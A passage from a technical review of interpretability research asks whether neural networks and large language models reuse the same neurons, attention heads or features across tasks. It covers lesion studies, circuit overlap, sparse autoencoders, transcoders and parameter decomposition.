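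Silencing, or lesioning, whole groups of neurons in this network showed which groups each task depended on. Two of the tasks presented the same two streams of evidence, but each required a decision based on a different stream. One group of neurons was active mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Lesioning the first group ruined only the first task, and lesioning the second group ruined only the second. Lesioning the third group impaired every decision task, including simpler ones with no evidence to ignore. The shared neurons probably made the decision, while the other two groups selected the evidence.

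In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined what such clusters compute. A recurrent network's activity changes over time, but for a constant input there are usually some patterns of activity, called fixed points, at which it stops changing. If nearby patterns drift towards a fixed point, the network can use it as a memory. To remember a direction, their networks formed a ring of fixed points, one for each angle.

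When a stimulus appears at 30 degrees, the network must remember it and then respond towards 30 degrees in one task, and in the opposite direction, towards 210 degrees, in another. During the stimulus, the network's activity moves to a different place for each task. After that, the network uses the same ring in both tasks, storing 30 degrees in the first and 210 in the second. The ring does the same computation for both tasks, so this is reuse and not just overlap.

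To check that the two rings were really one, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input that specifies the task from one task's value to the other's in 20 small steps, and located the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly without breaking up. They call a structure like this a dynamical motif. For two unrelated tasks, responding away from a stimulus after a delay and responding towards one immediately, the relevant fixed point jumped abruptly. A smooth path is good evidence of sharing, but a jump doesn't rule sharing out, because another path between the two inputs might have been smooth.

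In networks that learned 15 tasks, lesions supported this account. Lesioning the cluster that turns a remembered direction into a response harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. After the lesion, the fixed points hardly moved while the stimulus was present, but the ring no longer rotated to drive the output when a response was due. Some task periods had their own clusters, including those in which the network had to judge immediately whether two stimuli matched, probably because no other task needed the same computation.

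The best evidence for reuse comes from teaching a network a new task without changing the connections between its neurons. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on two tasks, one that required responding away from a stimulus and one that required remembering it. They then trained only the weights on the input that signals a third task, which combined the two requirements. The networks learned it about as fast as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked the "away" step either learned the new task slowly and unreliably or learned it by forming a new motif for that step while still reusing the memory motif.

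### Sharing without dedicated neurons

The number of clusters depends on the neurons' activation function. In the 20-task experiment, the researchers trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 percent of the networks whose activation function keeps growing with its input formed more than five clusters. About 80 percent of the networks whose activation function levels off at a maximum formed only two, the lowest number the method allowed.

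Driscoll and colleagues found that networks with an activation function ranging from −1 to 1 still had similar groups of tasks that shared activity patterns, but these groups no longer corresponded to separate sets of neurons. Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument, which assumes that activity can't be negative, may explain part of this. But one of the activation functions that level off in the 20-task experiment never goes below zero, and networks using it also formed few clusters.

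Lesioning neurons would therefore cause selective damage in a network where each reused step has its own neurons, but every lesion would harm many tasks in a network that spreads the same steps across shared neurons. Saha and colleagues saw the same problem when they could not separate two tasks by ablating neurons but partly succeeded by ablating directions.

### Faces and objects in one vision network

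Image networks often share their early layers. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues studied networks that recognise both faces and objects (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*). The networks had no built-in part for faces, but they separated into distinct systems for the two tasks. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps used more general visual processing, and the final stages relied on components dedicated to faces.

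*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports lesions in a network that had learned only to tell images apart, without category labels. Silencing its face-selective neurons caused different recognition errors from silencing its scene-selective neurons, and both sets of errors were predictable. Earlier work on single neurons found that a strong preference for a class was a poor guide to a neuron's importance, but here silencing a whole group of selective neurons did impair recognition. The network doesn't name objects, so the researchers added a component that reads categories from its activity, and the measured damage partly depends on that component.

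Separation can go as far as single classes. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of ten image classes, keeping the output weights for all ten. In a small image classifier, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while the other classes lost little. When airplanes were omitted, the network tended to mistake them for birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues found no such selective damage, but they grouped neurons by how they were connected, not by which classes depended on them.

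### Two modules joined by a few connections

In their two-digit task, described earlier, Béna and Goodman varied the wiring between the two halves of the network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they repeated the experiment with 25 neurons per half instead of 100 and also varied many other features of the setup.

They measure structural modularity with the score Q, computed here from connections instead of similarities. For two equal, fully connected halves with a fraction p of the possible cross-connections,

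$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Q is 0 when every cross-connection exists and 0.5, its maximum, when none do. It is 0.30 with a quarter of them present, 0.40 with one in nine and 0.49 with one in a hundred. The halves of the original network began to specialise at one or the other of these last two points, depending on the measure of specialisation. Almost all the change in function therefore happened near the top of the scale, where the wiring already looks highly modular. In the smaller network too, specialisation was weak even with Q above 0.4.

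The number of connections helps explain this. Two halves of 25 neurons have 625 possible connections in each direction, and one ninth of that is about 69. The task requires each half to send only one bit, whether its digit is odd or even, but 69 connections can easily carry the identity of the digit, which takes less than four bits. Training does not discourage a half from sending more than necessary.

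Training may even favour more communication between the halves. In the version with separate outputs, the half with the strongest response determines the answer. Often one half determined nearly all the answers, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman's measures count such a half as unspecialised, although determining the answer and supplying information are arguably different functions. Specialisation was higher when both halves fed a single output layer.

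Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When each half saw only its own digit, the number of cross-connections had the largest effect. When both halves saw both digits, module size had the largest effect, and the halves divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, and stronger when the halves had to recognise letters from two different sets.

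Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. With dense cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate, and with noisy images it continued to fall at each step. Whether a module looks shared can therefore depend on when a researcher tests it. Most of these results come from a separate classifier trained to recognise the digits from each half's activity. The classifier shows what information a half contains, but the network may not use that information, though the ablation measure followed a similar trend.

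### Why the studies disagree

Csordás and colleagues found almost no reuse of an identical function, while Driscoll and colleagues found reuse across many tasks. The difference is most likely due to how the tasks' inputs and outputs were arranged. The two sums had separate inputs and outputs, so reusing an adder would have meant learning to route both pairs of numbers to it. The cognitive tasks all used the same input channels and outputs, so the network didn't have to learn this routing.

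Sharing also depends on what the tasks require, since some of the cognitive tasks used motifs of their own despite having common inputs and outputs. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports on 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. For four similar kinds, the networks' activity during the task cue lay in largely overlapping sets of directions. The fifth required memory because it presented the options one after another, and its activity lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those of the other four. This evidence is only about activity, but it matches the lesion results.

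Limited capacity made Csordás and colleagues' network share weights but made Béna and Goodman's modules specialise. Both results fit the idea that limited capacity removes duplicates. With more capacity, the first network relearned the same function for each new task instead of reusing its existing weights, and both halves of the second recognised both digits instead of dividing the work.

Driscoll and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, because their two-task networks still shared motifs when they were nearly ten times larger and had no noise. Their standard training penalized activity and weights, so a second copy of a motif may increase the training loss even when the network has room for it, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

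Researchers also taught a network some of the cognitive tasks one after another, protecting the weights that earlier tasks needed. More neurons then served both of the decision tasks described above, and fewer specialised in one, than in networks that learned everything at once. Recordings from monkeys trained on similar tasks looked more like the networks trained one task at a time.

We can't infer from small networks how much sharing to expect in a large model. The researchers built the cognitive tasks from a short list of common steps, and Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the motifs are modular because the tasks are. A language model's training text comes with no such list, and no input specifies which task the model is doing. Fixed points are also easiest to find when the input stays constant for a while, but a language model receives a new token at every step. Superposition should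 matter most when a network has to store thousands of rare features, and these networks didn't have to, since they learned at most 20 tasks with a few hundred neurons.

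## Do large language models use the same neurons for different kinds of task?

Large language models mostly use different neurons for different kinds of task, if we count only the neurons that matter most. The top neurons for grammar, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning overlap little, though far more than chance would give. Attention heads seem to overlap more, but the evidence for that is weaker. All the models in this section are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights instead of being routed to different modules.

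### Two tasks that use the same attention heads

Early research on circuits explained one task at a time, and critics worried that every task might have its own circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this on GPT-2 Medium with two tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to name the recipient, such as Mary in "John gave the drink to Mary". In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

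The two circuits were traced backwards from the answer with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect on one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("John" in one task, "pencil" in the other) and end with mover heads, which attend to a candidate answer and copy it to the output. They differ in the middle, where the name task uses three inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and the colour task uses three other heads to pass on which object the question is about.

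The two circuits together contained 32 heads. Of these, 25 belonged to both circuits, four served only the name task and three served only the colour task. The paper's well-known overlap of 78 percent is a Jaccard index, the 25 shared heads divided by all 32. Two random sets of this size, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads.

An intervention then tested whether the common heads did the same job. GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours on offer. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Another head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, was almost idle. Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 percent without a single new mistake. The mover heads paid less attention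 to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the name circuit predicts. This is good evidence of reuse. (It isn't a way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.)

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to that of the name task, and they found much less overlap than 78 percent on two other tasks. For completing a range of years, only 3 of 18 components were also in the name circuit and 4 in the colour circuit. For naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 components were in both the name and colour circuits, and all four were mover heads.

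Overlap also fell in larger versions of GPT-2. The ten most important heads for the name task and the ten for the colour task had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten name heads in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of work on the colour task, four copying words and one suppressing them. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can rely on the same computation without sharing units.

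### Forty-six tasks in six models

The broadest comparison of neurons is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026 by Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT. They divided 46 tasks into four domains that each depend on a different network in the human brain. The language tasks test grammar and word meaning, and the formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks include predicting whether an object dropped into water will float, and the social tasks include judging how someone feels after winning or losing a competition.

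Every task consists of minimal pairs of prompts, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They used attribution patching to score each MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, then listed the top 0.1 percent for each task. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters, and each list contains 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

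The average Jaccard index was 12.9 percent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for two tasks from different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Clustering the tasks using only these overlaps came close to recovering the four domains, with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering them by the meaning of their prompts scored 0.39 at best.

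Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons on one task's list while the model worked on another task. They did this by setting each neuron to the value it takes on the other task's alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Ablating its neurons: loss on its other tasks | Ablating its neurons: loss in other domains | Ablating other domains' neurons: loss on its tasks |
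|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate domain. Ablating the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and ablating the reasoning neurons hardly affected language, which is a double dissociation. The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating its neurons harmed other social tasks more than non-social tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction.

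The size of these losses depends on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, using their average activations instead cut the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses were still larger within domains than across them. But because the loss within physical reasoning was so small, other neurons can evidently support it when the "physical" neurons are ablated, either because the ability is spread across more neurons than those identified or because later layers compensate.

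The tasks' wording alone might create the domains, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which solves 77 percent of the language pairs but fewer than 10 percent in each reasoning domain. Its overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but most of that came from the language tasks. Without those, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. This suggests that wording alone doesn't produce the pattern, but the evidence is limited because scores for tasks a model can't do may be mostly noise, which lowers overlap in every domain.

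Other work finds language partly separate from reasoning. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits for formal linguistic tasks, such as syntax and word forms, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, and found some separation between the two groups. Han and colleagues object that "functional" combines several abilities, so they split it into three categories. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar separation in five models. Its circuits for arithmetic and language had limited overlap, and circuits from one kind of task did poorly on the other.

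### What the domains have in common

An overlap of 3.0 percent is low beside 12.9 percent but about 60 times what chance would give. The comparison changes with the length of the lists:

| Neurons on each list | Within domains | Across domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

With the longest lists of important neurons, tasks from different domains share almost as many neurons as tasks from the same domain. Ablation shows the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5 percent of neurons lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The separation therefore holds only among the few most important neurons. This fits the toy models of superposition, in which the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

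Some of the overlap may be due to chance, because most of the important neurons for all four domains are in the same middle-to-late layers. Han and colleagues give no baseline that matches the layers, but we can estimate the effect. A Jaccard index of 3.0 percent means that two lists share 5.8 percent of their neurons. If each list holds 0.1 percent of the model's neurons, all in the same tenth of the layers, it contains 1 percent of the neurons in those layers, so the expected chance overlap is 1 percent. For chance overlap to reach 5.8 percent, both lists would have to be confined to about one layer in every 58. The models have 40 to 88 layers, and the important neurons are spread over many of them, so layer position can explain only a small part of the overlap.

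This estimate treats the neurons within a layer as interchangeable, which they aren't. A neuron with large output weights can affect the answer in almost any task. The form of the questions may also matter, though nobody has tested this. In some logic tasks the model chooses which statement is right or wrong, in one physical task it chooses which object is easier or harder to stack, and in several social tasks it chooses between two descriptions. Neurons that help to choose between stated options could appear on the lists for all three domains. Most language tasks only need the right form of the next word, which may be why language has the lowest overlap with the other domains.

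The shared neurons seem to have some effect. Across all four domains (language, social, formal and physical), the more a domain's neuron lists overlap with those of other domains, the more ablating its neurons harms performance in those other domains, but four domains are weak evidence. Han and colleagues mark the neurons that belong to two or more domains and plot them by layer, but they don't report how many there are or what happens when only those are ablated. Without that ablation, we can't tell whether these neurons are reused, hold unrelated features or serve every input.

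The true overlap in neurons between tasks is probably larger than any of these figures, because minimal pairs miss neurons that respond identically to both prompts in a pair, even if all 46 tasks need them.

### Choosing units by activity or by effect

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They borrowed a method from neuroscience that finds specialised brain regions by comparing activity in two conditions that differ mainly in the ability being studied. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about a photograph that no longer matches reality. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. For maths, they compared hard sums with easy ones.

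One study tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images on standard benchmarks after setting the 1 percent of units with the highest activation to zero. This did not harm the models significantly more than zeroing random units. On one maths benchmark, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. Zeroing the "maths" units also hurt performance on all three social benchmarks more than zeroing the "social" units did.

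Several differences in method could explain why the two studies disagree:

- Jamaa and colleagues selected units by how active they were, while Han and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the answer.
- Their units were entries in the output of each layer, not MLP neurons, and a single entry there is likely to contribute to many features.
- They removed ten times as large a share of the units. In Han and colleagues' own data, longer lists are much less specific.
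- They selected units from 20 stories, while each of Han and colleagues' tasks had between 204 and 2,664 pairs.
- A hard sum differs from an easy one mainly in difficulty. The brain network that this comparison targets responds to many kinds of demanding task, so the "maths" units may really be general-purpose units for hard problems, which would also matter for long social stories.

The first difference, how neurons are selected, is the easiest to check because *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared selection methods on the same tasks. It used two models that take images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Masking the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average activation lowered performance by 8.9 percent in the first model and 12.0 percent in the second. Masking neurons selected by their effect on the answer lowered it about twice as much, by 18.4 and 21.9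 percent, while masking random neurons lowered it by 1.2 and 2.0 percent. Since masking the most active neurons still did far more damage than masking random ones, the selection rule alone probably doesn't explain why Jamaa and colleagues found no difference. The kind of unit they used is another plausible cause.

The two studies differ least on social reasoning, where Han and colleagues' ablation results were also weakest. Neither group applied the other's method to its own tasks, so social reasoning may have no well-defined set of units.

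### The same sum in digits and in words

If a model reuses its arithmetic neurons, many of the neurons important for solving 44 + 22 should also be important for solving "forty-four plus twenty-two". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, then identified the 1 percent of neurons most important for each format.

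| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard index with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The lists for digits and English words have only a quarter of their neurons in common (an index of 0.145), though chance would give an index of about 0.005. The order of the formats was the same in all 13 models. Models whose English list overlapped more with their digit list also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not significant.

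Attribution patching usually measures a neuron's effect on the correct answer, which makes little sense if the model rarely gets it right, so de Varda and colleagues measured each neuron's effect on the answer the model gave. For every problem in words, they added up the scores of the neurons on the digit list to measure how much the model relied on them. The model almost always failed when this sum was low, and was more likely to succeed when it was high, though it still often got the answer wrong. Patching the neurons' real activations confirmed the link.

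Low overlap may therefore be a sign that a model hasn't learned to route a problem to the neurons that can solve it, like the small networks that learned a second adder because routing numbers to the first one was hard. But the evidence is only a correlation, and better training might improve both accuracy and overlap. De Varda and colleagues also say that their method can't identify which computation the shared neurons carry out. The model's uncertainty about the next token, a simpler signal, predicted success about as well as overlap did in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

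*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* seems to conflict with these results. It reports that overlap depends much more on the task than on whether numbers appear as digits or words. The models' accuracy may partly explain the difference. De Varda and colleagues included formats that the models mostly failed, and a model that fails a problem in words is less likely to be using its arithmetic neurons.

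*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares ranked lists of the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. For all four basic operations, the overlap between the three lists rises as the lists get longer, peaks and then falls. The paper concludes that a compact core of arithmetic neurons serves every format, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. However, a small set of general-purpose neurons at the top of every list would also make the overlap fall as the lists grow. Checking whether the core also appears in a task without arithmetic would distinguish the two explanations.

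### Tasks that combine images and text

Wang and colleagues also asked how much disabling the common neurons damages performance. Their two models answered questions about pictures, read text in them, wrote captions and matched images to sentences. All four tasks used the same images, so differences between the images couldn't explain differences between the lists of neurons found for each task.

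To build a list of neurons for each task, the researchers first found the attention heads that mattered most for that task. They then disrupted those heads and measured how much each neuron's contribution to the correct answer fell. This excludes neurons that are active but don't depend on information from these heads. Finally, they grouped the top 1 percent of neurons for each task by how many lists each neuron was on, and masked each group separately.

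Disabling neurons listed for two or more tasks hurt performance more than disabling neurons listed for only one, especially when one of the tasks was answering questions about pictures. For three of the four tasks, the most damaging group to disable was shared by exactly two tasks. Disabling neurons shared by all four did less damage, so general-purpose machinery doesn't seem to fully explain why shared neurons matter more. For captioning, the most damaging group included neurons for reading text, but once the researchers removed the text from the images, the neurons shared by captioning and question answering mattered most.

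This looks like the reverse of the MIT result, in which the most important neurons were the most specific. The tasks explain much of the difference, because all four of Wang and colleagues' tasks require the model to recognise what is in an image and connect it to words, which makes them closer to tasks from one domain. The comparison also favours the common neurons, because it reports the most damaging of several possible pairs. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues say that larger models may divide tasks among neurons differently.

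### Are heads shared more than neurons?

We would expect tasks to share more heads than neurons, because a mover head copies whatever it attends to, whether names, colours or capital cities, while a neuron responds to a more particular pattern. The 78 percent overlap Merullo and colleagues found between heads is far above any overlap between neurons in this section, even after subtracting chance. But they chose two similar tasks, so a fair test would need to compare heads and neurons on the same tasks.

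*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* comes closest to answering this question. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, and compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. Ablating another task's components hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for one selection method and 5.4 for the other. The effects of ablating neurons were much more specific to the task.

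However, the components in this study include whole MLP blocks as well as heads, and the blocks account for most of the overlap. In the Gemma-2 models, one of the two selection methods produced circuits that were more than 93 percent MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and only 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit with a tenth of the components contains about 23. If 22 of the 26 blocks were chosen at random for each of two tasks, about 19 would overlap, for a Jaccard index of 0.73. The very high component overlaps in these models are therefore close to what chance would produce when the method selects mostly MLP blocks. Two tasks may also need the same block but use different neurons inside it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shared components were again mostly MLP blocks, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles.

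The choice of method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the choice of task does. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

Neuron lists have the opposite problem, because they vary too much within a task. Li and Subramani found that the neurons important for at least half of a task's examples covered only about 4 percent of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78 to 89 percent for components. Low overlap between two tasks may therefore partly reflect differences between examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found similar variation in circuits made of connections. When a model had to match verbs to subjects, circuits from different groups of inputs differed about as much as circuits from different samples of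 the same group, though each circuit kept most of the model's accuracy. Han and colleagues didn't measure the overlap between two samples of the same task, so we don't know how close their 12.9 percent is to the highest possible value.

Results on instruction following fit the idea that heads are more general. Sun and colleagues found the routing heads in the middle layers, and also found instruction-specific modules in later layers that turned the signal into a response. But they didn't measure how much two skills overlap.

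*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues gave a small model, Pythia-410M, long strings of two symbols and selected eight heads that made its preference between "yes" and "no" depend on how often each symbol appeared. They then tested these heads on a different task, where the model read 16 short reports that something was open or closed and judged whether one state had more support. Setting the eight heads to zero lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. Zeroing eight heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

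The heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might only help to write "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues say that they can't tell which from their experiment. The answer words affect which heads are selected. When the researchers repeated the selection on the symbol strings with other pairs of answers, the heads for "various" and "successful" had a Jaccard index of 0.61 with those for "yes" and "no", but 0.24 with those for "cat" and "dog".

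## Can a unit with several roles be split into parts with one role each?

A unit with several roles can often be split, at least partly. A neuron that matters for two tasks may take part in two separate features, and a researcher who finds those features can remove one and leave the other in place. If removing a single feature still harms both tasks, both probably depend on that feature. Sparse autoencoders and related methods split a network's activations into such parts, and parameter decomposition splits its weights. Both approaches can recover the correct parts in toy networks where researchers already know what they are. In language models, the number of parts found depends on the method's settings as well as on the model.

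### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

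Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model. The encoder, on the left, computes the strength f of every feature, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature. The decoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's strength and adds them up to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

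$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises using many features at once, for example by summing their strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some SAEs instead keep only the k strongest features for each token, a rule called TopK. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. A sparsity rule is necessary because a dictionary with more features than neurons can rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways.

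Suppose three neurons carry two features. French text has the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a plural noun has the pattern (1, 0, 1), so neuron 1 belongs to both. An encoder can separate them with these weights:

- French = ⅓ × neuron 1 + ⅔ × neuron 2 − ⅓ × neuron 3
- Plural = ⅓ × neuron 1 − ⅓ × neuron 2 + ⅔ × neuron 3

| Input | Activations of the three neurons | French feature | Plural feature |
|---|---|---|---|
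| French, singular | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| English, plural | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French, plural | 5, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |

On the French plural, neuron 1 has an activation of 5, with 3 from the French feature and 2 from the plural feature. Ablating the neuron would damage both features. Subtracting only the French feature leaves activations of 2, 0, 2, the same as for an English plural. If the model then treats the text as English but still chooses "are" over "is", the neuron had two roles and the SAE has separated them.

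### Tracing which computations use a feature

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but it doesn't show how the network computes them. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature therefore has input and output weights that stay the same on every prompt, and researchers can follow a signal from one feature to the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

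The adding feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was found with this method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million transcoder features. For each prompt, they kept the original attention patterns and added an error term for whatever the features missed. They then drew an attribution graph in which points are active features and arrows show how strongly each feature affects the others and the answer. After removing points and arrows that had little effect, they tested the graph by changing features in the real model.

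Comparing graphs for several prompts shows which features their computations share. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. A shared feature can also lead to different results in different contexts. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also supply the 9 to the multiplication when the context indicates another step.

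Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as proof that these mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. Their attribution graphs also leave out any effect that a feature has by changing where attention heads attend.

### Features shared between languages

To look for reuse across languages, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so some features were active in every language without mattering strongly in all of them.

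Interventions gave better evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for "antonym" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language on all three prompts. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot" in each language. The outputs matched the meaning of the inserted features, as they should if the languages reuse one computation. However, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt, well outside the model's normal range.

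Anthropic also measured overlap on a broader set of texts by calculating the Jaccard index between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation, with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were mostly language-specific. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Anthropic reports that the share of common features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though part of the gap could come from the dictionaries, since each model needs its own. The higher overlap is compatible with the falling overlap between heads in larger versions of GPT-2, since different heads can compute the same feature.

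In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for saying "large" act more directly on the English word than on its translations, which rely more on language-specific features. This might only reflect how much English was in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests this idea by training models on different mixtures of languages. Shared circuits formed even without English or any other dominant language, and changing a few features in the final layers switched the output language.

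Similar representations alone would be much weaker evidence of sharing. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three models that had each learned only English, Chinese or French. After a rotation, their representations of the same story correlated more strongly than those of untrained models, by 0.05 to 0.15 depending on the layer. The three models share no units, so such similarity can arise without sharing.

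### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of weight components, each of which should do one job. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

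Suppose a neuron receives a French signal with weight 3 and a plural signal with weight 2. We can split its weights (3, 2) into (3, 0) and (0, 2), so that an input with only one of the signals needs only one component. We could also split them into (1, 1) and (2, 1), but then a French singular would need both components. The requirement to use as few components as possible for each input therefore favours the first split, which gives each role its own component even though the neuron serves both.

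Suppose two tasks both use the French signal. If each task had its own copy of (3, 0), the copies would add up to (6, 0) instead of the original weight, so the weight stays in one component that both tasks need. In principle, this separates the three kinds of sharing: a reused weight gives one component that several tasks need, unrelated roles give separate components, and general machinery gives a component that nearly every input needs.

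The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then trains the sum of the highest-ranked components to reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues applied it to the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, and it found one component per feature. The components' directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components were about 11 percent too short.

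Another test used a network that has to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron helps with several functions. The method again found a component for each function, but some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them could impair that function too.

### A component that every function needs

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimate with random ablation. A small trained function predicts the causal importance g of each component for each input, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, so a component with g = 0.2 can shrink to a fifth of its size, while one with g = 1 is unchanged. Training keeps the output close to the original and pushes every g towards 0, so a component counts as unimportant only if the network works without it in many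 random combinations of ablations.

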